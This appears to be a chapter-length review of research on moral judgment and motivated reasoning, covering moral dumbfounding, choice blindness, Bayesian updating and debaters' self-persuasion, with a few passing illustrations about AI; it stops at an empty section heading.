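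5. **Reasoned judgment.** You reason your way to a conclusion that overrides your first intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and you have attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, you may state the reasoned conclusion while still feeling the opposite.
6. **Private reflection.** You imagine yourself in Robert's position and have a new intuition that conflicts with the first. You then follow the stronger of the two, or apply a principle to decide between them.

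Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment. He expects private reasoning to change a judgment only occasionally, except perhaps among philosophers and others who are used to it. He thinks reasoning has more influence when people reason with each other. If Robert is your friend too, you and the woman who complained about him may exchange arguments, each hoping to make the other see his behavior differently. Haidt expects your views to move closer together if at least one of you began without a strong intuition. If you both began with strong and opposite intuitions, as people often do about abortion, arguing may push you further apart.

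Mercier and Sperber also think that reasoning works mainly between people, but they expect listeners to respond to how good an argument is. They focus on the intuition that a conclusion follows from its premises, whereas Haidt focuses on the feeling that an act is good or bad, which a vivid story could produce as easily as a sound argument.

Haidt describes how people make moral judgments but does not recommend that they judge this way. He cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions can do great damage in public policy and public health. He also presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, partly because much of his evidence comes from research on other kinds of judgment.

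In one of his arguments, Haidt reinterprets a study by Elliot Turiel and colleagues. People in the study who thought that acts such as abortion, pornography and incest were wrong also tended to say that the acts caused harm, while people who accepted them generally did not. Turiel and colleagues concluded that people's factual beliefs shape their moral judgments. For example, someone who believes that life begins at conception will usually oppose abortion. Haidt replies that the moral judgment could instead shape the factual belief. Someone who already feels that abortion is wrong may come to believe that life begins at conception because that belief supports the feeling.

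### A story designed to leave no reasons

One way to separate a judgment from its reasons is to ask about an act to which the usual reasons don't apply. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) uses such a story, about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister traveling in France during a college vacation. They decide to have sex, and use two forms of contraception. Both enjoy it, but they decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, and it makes them feel closer to each other.

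The researchers interviewed 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The interviewer argued against each student's judgment of the siblings' behavior. If the student said it was wrong, the interviewer replied that nobody had been harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. Students would mention the dangers of inbreeding and then remember the contraception. They would predict that the siblings would suffer emotionally, although the story ruled this out. Many ended by saying that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Moral dumbfounding is holding to a moral judgment while being unable to give a reason for it.

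At the beginning, 20 percent of the students said the siblings' behavior was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. The remaining 68 percent overstates how common dumbfounding is, because it includes any student who still had a reason the interviewer had not answered. Both critics and supporters have nonetheless used it as a measure of dumbfounding.

The comparison between stories is better evidence. The researchers also asked students about the Heinz story, where people can easily find ordinary reasons on both sides. Students made few declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" about Heinz and significantly more about the siblings. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of course notes, describes a follow-up in which half the students did an attention task that left them less able to think. These students were dumbfounded more often, but their judgments were the same and they were no easier to persuade.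 If reasoning had produced the judgments, interfering with it should have changed some of them.

This rested on very little published evidence. The study appeared as a Lund University psychology department report. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) noted in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* that moral psychologists had discussed the study widely, although no peer-reviewed journal had published it and nobody had directly replicated it.

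### Whether people believed the story

A student who thinks that Julie and Mark will be hurt has a good reason to condemn what they did, even if an interviewer won't accept it. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found different parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

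Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, much as the original study had. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none of the 19 who heard the devil's advocate changed their minds. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, and 17 withdrew at least one reason after hearing the counterargument. By the original study's standards, most of these students were dumbfounded. When the interviewer then asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

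The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of these students, and all 17 agreed they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Some could not explain why they had. Most said they had felt under pressure, or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would occur. Several had dropped reasons that the counterargument did not address. For example, ten students had said that incest was wrong in itself, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason.

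In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count only people who had no reason for condemning the siblings. They gave 53 students three surveys over a semester. In the first, students judged whether the siblings' behavior was OK. In the second, four weeks later, they said whether they believed it was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Only 14 students believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that such an act is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings.

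The researchers interviewed those four. One woman withdrew her condemnation, and another decided that breaking a norm could be wrong without causing harm. One man said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The other man admitted that his answers were inconsistent but did not change them. Royzman and colleagues therefore count one dumbfounded person out of 53, or about 2 percent, which they say does not differ significantly from zero.

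Dividing the number of dumbfounded students by 53 makes dumbfounding seem rarer than the evidence shows, because 39 of the 53 had a supporting reason and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. It is fairer to compare students with and without a supporting reason. Of the 39 with one, 32 (82 percent) had condemned the siblings, compared with 4 of the 14 without one (29 percent), so condemnation clearly goes together with having a reason for it.

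But this doesn't tell us whether the students' beliefs about harm came before their judgments. They judged the act four weeks before they said whether they believed it was harmless, and some may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. Haidt made the same point about abortion, and Royzman and colleagues accept that it may apply to many students in their second study. They cite research by Kurt Gray and colleagues suggesting that people quickly and automatically infer harm from wrongness. They reply that a belief can be sincere wherever it came from, and that someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason. This is a good objection to describing those students as having no reasons, but it isn't evidence that their reasons produced their judgments.

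Haidt had some evidence that doubts about harm are not the whole explanation. In a 1993 study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most said nobody was hurt but usually still called the acts wrong. Their feelings about witnessing the acts predicted their judgments better than what they said about harm. Royzman and colleagues point out that relatively liberal University of Pennsylvania students in the same study did not condemn such acts when they saw no harm. The people who did condemn them tended to hold broader moral codes that include respect for authority and tradition, and those codes gave them reasons. When Royzman and colleagues put a similar flag story to 26 Pennsylvania students, 27 percent called the act morally wrong, citing the flag's meaning and the nation's history.

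### Whether the siblings were just lucky

People could also accept that nobody was harmed and still object that the siblings took a risk. Most people condemn drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) used a milder version of the story in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. People who thought it more likely that the act could have caused harm also judged it more wrong. The correlation across 238 people was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

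A second experiment, with 205 people, also asked how disgusted they felt. Ratings of how wrong the act was had a correlation of 0.61 with perceived risk and 0.80 with disgust. Stanley and colleagues point out that risk and disgust were also correlated with each other, so earlier researchers who credited disgust may have been measuring the effect of risk. But the apparent effect of risk could also come from disgust, so the correlations don't show which matters more. Royzman and colleagues had found that physical disgust no longer predicted condemnation once they took into account doubts about the siblings' relationship.

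Stanley and colleagues also drew some people's attention to harms that could have occurred but did not, and those people judged the acts more severely. A reason can therefore affect how harshly someone judges an act, which makes it hard to maintain that reasons always come after the judgment. Haidt could reply that thinking about possible harm gave people a new intuition, as his model allows. However, making a harsh judgment harsher is easier than reversing it, and people in the dumbfounding interviews rarely reversed theirs.

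### Counting the people with no reason

McHugh and colleagues tested dumbfounding with explicit measures in a 2017 article. They interviewed people about four scenarios and challenged the reasons they gave. In 17 percent of cases people admitted that they had no reason, and in 9 percent they gave an unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong". In a later computer version of the task, people could choose to admit that they had no reason, and 20 percent of a college sample and 16 percent of an online sample did so. Counting unsupported declarations in their written answers raised these figures to 32 and 24 percent.

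Researchers disagree about whether to count such declarations. McHugh and colleagues treat "because it's incest" as circular, while Royzman and colleagues treat it as shorthand for a rule. Six of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed began with such declarations, and when asked to elaborate, all six appealed to a norm that the siblings had broken. People usually accept "because it was a lie" as a reason, and it is hard to see why naming incest should be different, so the lower figures are safer.

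In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied to the finding that dumbfounding almost disappears. They argued that interviewing the last four students put them under pressure to be consistent, which may have removed real cases of dumbfounding. Their main objection was that agreeing with a reason doesn't mean that the reason guided your judgment. In their example, John suggests going swimming and Pat refuses because it is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!", although he had already refused for a different reason.

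McHugh and colleagues therefore asked 110 people to explain their judgment of the siblings in their own words before answering most of the questions that Royzman and colleagues had used. After reading counterarguments, 20 people chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." When McHugh and colleagues excluded everyone who agreed with a harm-based or norm-based reason, as Royzman and colleagues had done, none of the 14 people who remained were dumbfounded. When they excluded only people who had both agreed with a reason and written it down themselves, 8 of the 52 who remained were dumbfounded.

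| Study | Who counted as dumbfounded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues | People who did not accept the siblings' behavior by the end of the interview | 68% of 31 |
| Royzman and colleagues, third study | People with no supporting reason who still condemned the siblings after an interview | 1 of 53 (2%) |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2017, college sample | People who admitted having no reason | 20% |
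| McHugh and colleagues, 2017, online sample | People who admitted having no reason | 16% |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2020, everyone | People who admitted having no reason | 20 of 110 (18%) |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2020, without those who agreed with a reason | People who admitted having no reason | 0 of 14 |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2020, without those who agreed with a reason and wrote it down | People who admitted having no reason | 8 of 52 (15%) |

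McHugh and colleagues have some support for their stricter test of what counts as a person's reason. Of the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with the siblings' behavior, 12 had agreed with a reason for condemning it, which suggests that agreeing with a reason is weak evidence that it guides a person's judgment. But people also fail to write down reasons they have, especially in an online survey that pays 50 cents, so the stricter test probably counts some people as dumbfounded when they are not. The results suggest that a minority of people will condemn the siblings while admitting that they have no reason, and that some of this minority have a reason they did not mention. In a second study, McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people applied the harm principle consistently in other situations. Few did, and the study again found evidence of dumbfounding.

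Nearly all this research used Western participants, but *Moral Dumbfounding* reports that in 2023 McHugh, Zhang and colleagues also found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. In the Chinese sample, the story that produced the most dumbfounding was about a woman who cooks and eats flesh from a body donated for research. In the other two, it was the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The original explanation does not easily account for the trolley result, because the problem involves obvious harm and gives people plenty of reasons on both sides. People may say they have no reason because a question is hard to answer, and not only because they have a feeling they can't justify.

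### Defending an answer they never gave

In choice blindness studies, people often miss that their answer has been switched and then defend the switched answer. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), before Trouche and colleagues borrowed it for logic problems.

In one study, 160 people filled in a survey on a clipboard, rating how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some rated general moral principles, while others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came away, uncovering a version in which two statements had the opposite meaning,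 while the ratings beside them stayed the same. Someone who had agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should not.

The experimenters then asked participants to explain some of their answers, including the two reversed ones. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal as their own opinion. Many argued for it coherently, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

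These people were not necessarily making up their reasons. Some may have seen good arguments on both sides of the surveillance debate and given whichever ones the question seemed to call for. Others may have misremembered a weak opinion or been reluctant to contradict a form in their own handwriting. Even so, if they could observe what had led to their answers, they should have found it harder to explain the opposite ones.

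Later experiments have mostly supported the result. Before a Swedish election, Hall and colleagues altered voters' answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. Afterward, nearly half were willing to consider voting for the other coalition. In a large study in Argentina that Andrés Rieznik and colleagues published in 2017, people again accepted altered political answers. But they were less confident in those answers, even when they had not noticed a change, and the researchers did not find the shift in voting intentions seen in Sweden.

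Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that accepting a switched answer can change what people think. Participants in a survey of political opinions corrected only about half of the switched answers, and their opinions were still closer to the switched answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people asked to give arguments for those answers. A second experiment produced the same results. An argument that someone makes up afterwards can therefore become part of why they hold the view.

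### Order, search and dependence

Choice blindness is the clearest evidence that reasons can come after the judgment. A participant who defends a reversed answer can't have reached it through the argument she gives, because she originally gave the opposite answer. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also chose before they explained, and their choice was affected by the position of the items, which their explanations didn't mention. The dumbfounding studies are weaker evidence, because participants stated their judgment first but may have already thought of their reasons.

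None of these experiments directly measured whether people look only for supporting reasons. Haidt's second link is the claim that they do, and he supports it with other research, including Kunda's review of motivated reasoning. The students who tried one reason after another for condemning the siblings fit his description, but the interviewer had asked them to justify a judgment, so we don't know what they would have looked for on their own.

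Dumbfounding mainly tests whether a person's judgment depends on the reasons they give for it. The interviewer attacks those reasons and sees whether the judgment survives, which it nearly always does. None of the 19 students whom Royzman and colleagues challenged changed their minds, and only 8 of the 110 people in McHugh and colleagues' first 2020 study did. But far fewer people kept a judgment after losing every reason they had, and only those people are open to the criticism that reasons make no difference to them. Stanley and colleagues found that at least one reason, the risk of harm, does affect people's judgments.

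Choice blindness suggests the opposite about dependence. Many of Hall and colleagues' participants gave up their original opinion, at least for the length of a conversation, although nobody had argued against it.

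## The case that people respond to reasons more than these findings suggest

Some psychologists and philosophers think these findings make people look less reasonable than they are. They argue that people who seem biased may be relying sensibly on what they already know, that some well-known effects have weakened in later studies, and that a reason can be useful even if someone finds it after making the judgment. Royzman's critique of dumbfounding, which attributes people's condemnation to their doubts about the story, also supports this view.

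### Two readers of the same study

Suppose an AI company reports that its new monitoring software catches AI systems that deceive their users. Before reading the report, Clara and David each thought there was a 50 percent chance that the software works. But Clara thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the company tests its products honestly, and David thinks the chance is 20 percent. They agree that an honest test gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and that a dishonest company would announce success whatever the test showed.

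Each of them has to compare how likely the report would be if the software works with how likely it would be if the software doesn't.

- **Clara.** If the software works, the chance of a favorable report is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The report is about 4.8 times as likely if the software works, so her odds go from 1 to 1 to 4.8 to 1, or 83 percent.
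- **David.** The same sums give 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98 and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82. The report is only 1.2 times as likely if the software works, so he ends at 54 percent.

Both followed Bayes's rule, multiplying their earlier odds by how much more likely the evidence was if the claim was true than if it was false. Neither made a mistake, although an observer might suspect that David dislikes AI companies too much to listen.

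Now suppose the company had reported that the software failed. A dishonest company would never publish that, so both readers would infer that the test was honest and lower their estimate to 10 percent. David gives the company's research almost no weight when the company reports success and full weight when it reports failure. A prejudiced reader might do the same, but David doesn't prefer either result.

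Earlier beliefs can have the same effect as trust. In the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents each gave worse ratings to the study they disagreed with. Suppose a supporter is 90 percent sure that the penalty deters crime and thinks a new study has a 50 percent chance of being sound. A sound study would be right nine times out of ten, and a flawed one would be no more accurate than a coin toss. She should raise the chance that the study is sound to 62 percent if it finds deterrence and lower it to 26 percent if it finds none, even though the methods are identical. A finding of no deterrence should also make her less sure that the penalty deters crime, taking her from 90 percent to 79. An opponent who began only 10 percent sure of deterrence would rate that same study as more likely to be sound and drop to about 5 percent.

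### Why common experiments can't tell the difference

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that two standard experimental designs often cannot distinguish people like these from motivated reasoners. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same study methods to all participants but tell some that the result was politically welcome and others that it was unwelcome. In "party cues", researchers attribute the same information to different parties. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) gives the example of a welfare policy that people support more when they hear that their own party backs it.

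Researchers assign people to these conditions at random, which makes the groups alike on average. But to attribute the difference in answers to motivation, they must also assume excludability, which means that whatever they changed affects people's answers only through the motive they are studying. Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often violate this assumption. Switching a study's result changes how welcome the result is, but also how well it fits what people already believe. Naming a party gives people information, because a voter who has usually agreed with her party can reasonably take its support as a sign that she would like the policy. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, since both explanations predict the same difference.

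Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, reach a similar conclusion about the political divide over climate change. They think the evidence fits equally well with people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. The experiments therefore don't establish motivated reasoning, though people may still engage in it.

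Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how group identity affects belief, partly agrees. In *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he accepts that researchers can't prove bias just by showing that people didn't change their minds. But Kahan (2016) argues that a person's wish to fit in with her group can shape both her existing beliefs and how much weight she gives to new evidence. Her earlier belief will then seem to explain her judgment of the evidence, even though both came from the same motive. David, for example, would make the same calculation whether his distrust came from the company's record or from friends who all despise it. Kahan therefore favors experiments in which everyone weighs the same evidence, while the researchers vary whether it seems to suit each participant's political group.

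People can correct misplaced trust if they find out who was right. In the experiments in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants at first favored information from their own side, but with feedback they learned to trust credible sources of any party. They learned less well when the sources' reliability was more uncertain. Nobody can get such feedback on a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so people who start with misplaced trust may keep it for a long time.

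Celniker tried to avoid the problem in four experiments with 4,010 people by having some participants judge the quality of a study's methods before learning its results and others judge it afterwards. Political beliefs influenced the second group more, mainly by making people mark down studies with unwelcome results. This is good evidence that the results affected their judgment, but the supporter of the death penalty also had reason to think less of a study's methods after seeing an implausible result.

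In *Of preferences and priors*, which reports the same experiments, Celniker and Peter Ditto found, more tellingly, that what people wanted to be true biased their ratings independently of what they already believed. Wanting something to be true is not evidence for it, so ordinary updating can't explain this bias. A defender of the updating explanation could say that the survey measured beliefs imprecisely and that people's preferences reflected beliefs it missed, but she would need to show that the measurement error was large enough to produce the effect.

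People can also weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still end up with a distorted view because of what they chose to read. *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (Ditto, Celniker and colleagues, 2024) concludes that favoritism toward one's own side is robust, both in what partisans seek out and in what they believe. The example of Clara and David doesn't address the effect of choosing what to read, since both read the same report.

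### Whether skill with numbers makes bias worse

One famous study seemed to show that better reasoners are more biased. Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic published *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* in 2017. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a fictional trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
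| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works, but 75 percent of those who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, which reversed the correct answer.

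People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but on the gun problem they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among people who were less good with numbers, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues called this effect motivated numeracy and suggested that people use their ability selectively, to protect their group's beliefs.

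Later researchers have not confirmed that numeracy makes the gap wider. An early failed replication by Ballarini and Sloman was hard to interpret because they were mainly testing a way to reduce bias. A guest post on Kahan's blog, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether it was a convincing replication. Persson and colleagues then repeated the study with a large sample in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and did not reproduce the effect either. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the US population.

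These replications remove the most alarming part of the original claim, that skill makes partisans more biased, but partisans could still be equally biased at every level of skill. A wrong answer here is also harder to defend as ordinary updating, because the question was what the numbers in the table showed, and answering it doesn't require an opinion about guns. Earlier beliefs might still affect who checks, because someone whose first impression fits what she expects has less reason to calculate the percentages. Trouche and colleagues give the same explanation for why people miss the flaws in their own arguments.

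### Opposed groups that move the same way

Alexander Coppock, a political scientist, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people who disagree usually move in the same direction when they read the same evidence. He analyzed many survey experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to receive information about a policy. People on both sides typically shifted their views in the direction the information supported, and by similar small amounts. If people mainly used evidence to defend what they already thought, the two sides might have moved further apart instead.

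Coppock and Andrew Guess also revisited the death penalty experiment. Lord and colleagues had asked participants how much their views had changed, and supporters and opponents reported moving in opposite directions. Coppock and Guess instead randomly varied which evidence people read and compared the attitudes of the resulting groups. They found no sign that unwelcome evidence made people more extreme. People can think poorly of a study and still move toward its conclusion, as the imaginary supporter did when she went from 90 percent to 79.

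Two groups can move in parallel and still both move too little. If they start far apart and each gives new evidence half the weight it deserves, they will remain far apart. Researchers in these experiments also choose what people read, so they can't observe whether people would search for evidence one-sidedly. And some attachments hardly move. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, confirm that typical campaign messages don't change which party Americans identify with. When they asked people to imagine extraordinary events that favored the other party, such as their own party causing an economic collapse, 12 percent of partisans imagined switching.

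### An experiment designed by people who disagreed

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, whether both sides are equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers who had published in support of each view jointly designed and carried out a test of their disagreement. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity but all agreed on only one, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A moderator from none of the three camps analyzed the data.

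Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. The statements came in pairs, one welcome to Democrats and the other to Republicans. For example, some people read that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then saw evidence for the statement, attributed to a source that both sides trusted about equally, and rated the statement again. In the first study the evidence was a single sentence about researchers' findings, and in the second it looked like a blog post.

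| Bowes and colleagues | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Rated a statement more accurate after the evidence | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| Did not change their rating | 11–24% | 22–35% |
| Rated it less accurate | 18–25% | 11–17% |
| Average shift toward the evidence, liberals | 20.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Average shift toward the evidence, conservatives | 17.7 points | 12.8 points |

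*The ranges cover the different topics.*

Most people moved toward the evidence, and their politics made little difference to how far they moved. Across the 6,181 people in both studies, conservatives and people with more extreme views moved slightly less. A typical difference in conservatism or extremism (one standard deviation) corresponded to at most about 1.5 points less movement. The team agreed on these numbers but expected supporters of different theories to interpret them differently. People who think conservatives are more rigid can point to the difference appearing in both studies, and those who think both sides are alike to its small size.

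The experiment is better evidence about differences between groups than about how well people reason, because the groups would look alike even if everyone had changed their beliefs only half as much as they should have. Everyone also saw evidence before giving the second rating, so some may have raised their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that possibility. They also couldn't tell whether people kept their new beliefs. Participants learned little about how the research was done, so those who changed their ratings may have done so more because they trusted a university than because they weighed a reason.

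### What a late reason can be good for

A reason may be useful even if it played no part in the decision. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that people learn something when they invent reasons for what they have already done. Habits, instincts and social norms influence much of what people do. These often contain useful information that the person has never put into words, and rationalizing is a way to extract it.

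For example, a driver always slows down at one bend on her way to work because of small frights she no longer remembers. When a passenger asks why she slows down, she looks for a belief that would make her behavior sensible and answers that the bend is dangerous. She hadn't been reasoning from that belief, so her explanation is false. But the belief is probably true, and it lets her do things the habit alone didn't, such as warn a visitor or choose a safer cycling route for her daughter.

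Cushman therefore calls rationalization a useful fiction. His account gives private reasoning a purpose besides persuasion, as does Evans's objection that people also reason to foresee consequences. It also explains why people come to believe the reasons they invent, as Strandberg's participants seemed to when their opinions shifted toward answers they had never given. If people invented reasons only to protect their reputation, they would have less need to believe them.

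But those participants' switched answers contained no information about what they had learned, so reasons built on them could only mislead. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise could learn nothing about quality from having chosen the stockings on the right. Cushman's argument works when experience or evolution has shaped a response to fit the problem, and nobody has an evolved instinct about advanced AI. If Ben got his teenage fear of machines from films, he would learn little about AI by finding reasons for it. The same goes for a skeptic who dismisses the danger because the software he grew up with was harmless.

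### May's defense of moral reasoning

The philosopher Joshua May argues more broadly in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that people reach moral judgments mainly by inference, often quickly and without awareness. He counts unconscious inference, which earlier sections have called intuition, as reasoning. For instance, people judge a harm differently if someone intended it, or if someone caused it rather than let it happen. These distinctions matter morally, so a judgment that follows them responds to reasons, whether or not the person can state those reasons.

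Another explanation of dumbfounding is that someone who can't explain a moral judgment, such as her answer to the trolley problem, may be following a rule she has never put into words. In 2006, Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser found that people judged harm worse when it was a means to a goal than when it was a side effect, but few could state that principle when asked to justify their answers.

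May also argues that feelings alone have less influence than many psychologists have claimed. Some experimenters had reported that people judged more harshly when disgusted by something irrelevant, such as a bad smell. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments and found a very small average effect, which might disappear after accounting for unpublished studies. May argues that such results create a dilemma for critics who want to dismiss a large class of moral judgments, because they need an influence that is both powerful and morally irrelevant. Disgust from a bad smell has too little effect, and intention, which strongly affects people's judgments, is morally relevant.

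Haidt can accept much of this, since he expects intuitions to respond to features such as cruelty or betrayal. But an unconscious inference doesn't make the reason a person states afterwards any more accurate. May and Haidt therefore disagree partly about what to call reasoning, but more substantially about how far to trust the judgments these inferences produce. An inference that nobody can put into words is hard for others to check, so a bad one may feel as obvious as a good one. May's dilemma also defends moral judgment in general better than it defends any particular view, because a critic may still find that something irrelevant strongly influenced one person's opinion.

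### Tests that could settle the disagreement

Most of the evidence that people update when given evidence fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, which predicts that listeners respond to good arguments when they have nothing to defend. The theory differs from ordinary updating in what it predicts when people do have something to defend. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) devised a test of this that changes the order in which people receive information. Someone who follows Bayes's rule multiplies her odds once for each piece of evidence, so she ends with the same belief whatever the order. But if learning which side she is on changes how she interprets later evidence, the order will matter.

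In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot propositions. For each one, they read a reason for or against it and learned which party's politicians supported it, in random order. People showed the usual signs of bias. They rated a reason about 10 points higher out of 100 when it fitted their earlier view, and their own party's endorsement influenced them more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came first than when it came after the reason, as the researchers would expect if people simply treated it as information.

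In the second experiment, the researchers told participants nothing about parties and assigned them to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favor were more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against, by about 7 percent if they learned their side after reading the information and by nearly 12 percent if they learned it before. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many people believe, and that it may arise mainly when people are arguing.

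This result suggests that people update in the ordinary way when they are only evaluating, and reason as the argumentative theory predicts when they expect to argue. It isn't decisive because, as Little and Nunnari point out, a motive that had shaped someone's beliefs before the experiment would not produce an order effect. They also expected people who knew their side early to remember more of the information that helped it, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

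Haidt expects reasons to have more influence when intuitions are weak, and few people have strong moral feelings about a ballot proposition on voting methods. He could also describe the shifts that Bowes and colleagues recorded as social persuasion, in which people adopt a view because someone they trust holds it. Changing the order of information is a poor test of his model, because people have a strong moral intuition as soon as they understand what someone did. Researchers would learn more by removing the reason a person gives, checking that she sincerely accepts it no longer applies, and seeing whether she condemns the act less. Haidt would expect most people to keep the judgment and look for another reason. May could reply that an unstated reason still influenced the judgment, so researchers would also have to change the facts of the case one at a time and see which changes affect it.

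## Whether experts and practiced advocates reason differently

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers. The people who argue about AI in public are mainly researchers, writers and campaigners, who know more about their subject and have more practice at arguing. Practice might teach them to notice when they are fooling themselves, or it might only make them better at defending what they already think. Researchers have studied this question in competitive debaters, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

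### Debaters who argue the side they are given

Self-persuasion is coming to believe a position because one has to argue for it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied it at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions on subjects such as geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. Most were students, but on average they had been debating for more than two years.

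At these competitions, the organizers announce a motion and assign debaters at random to argue for or against it. Debaters get 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debate for about an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed them at the start of the competition, after they had prepared for each debate, and again after the debate. The surveys covered:

- how likely the debaters thought it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
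- how likely they thought it was that the side arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Leaving out their own debate kept this separate from confidence in their own skill.
- how they would divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause fitted one side of the motion.

Debaters could win money for accurate answers to the first two kinds of question, and they had the best chance of winning if they reported what they believed. If a debater said that a statement was 70 percent likely, her chance of winning the prize was 1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 91 percent if the statement was true and 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent if it was false. If she believed 70 percent, she would have a 79 percent chance of winning by saying so, but only a 75 percent chance if she exaggerated to 90 percent.

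At the start of the competition, before the debaters knew the motions, those who would later argue for and against them had the same factual beliefs on average. Fifteen minutes of preparation made the two sides' beliefs diverge.

| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | In standard deviations | After debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (out of 100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side for the motion (out of 100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 |
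| Donations (on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

*The confidence figure after debating comes only from the online competitions, where the gap after preparing was 6.9.*

The donation gap after preparing was small enough that it could be due to chance. The other two gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen debater arguing for the motion would give an answer more favorable to it than a randomly chosen debater arguing against it roughly 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the assigned side had no effect.

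Across all three measures, the average effect on debaters was 21 percent of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies, or about 28 percent without the donations. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have been more willing to publish large effects, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people were easy to sway. The effect also varied widely between motions, so the result for one topic is a poor predictor of the result for another.

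### What the random draw rules out

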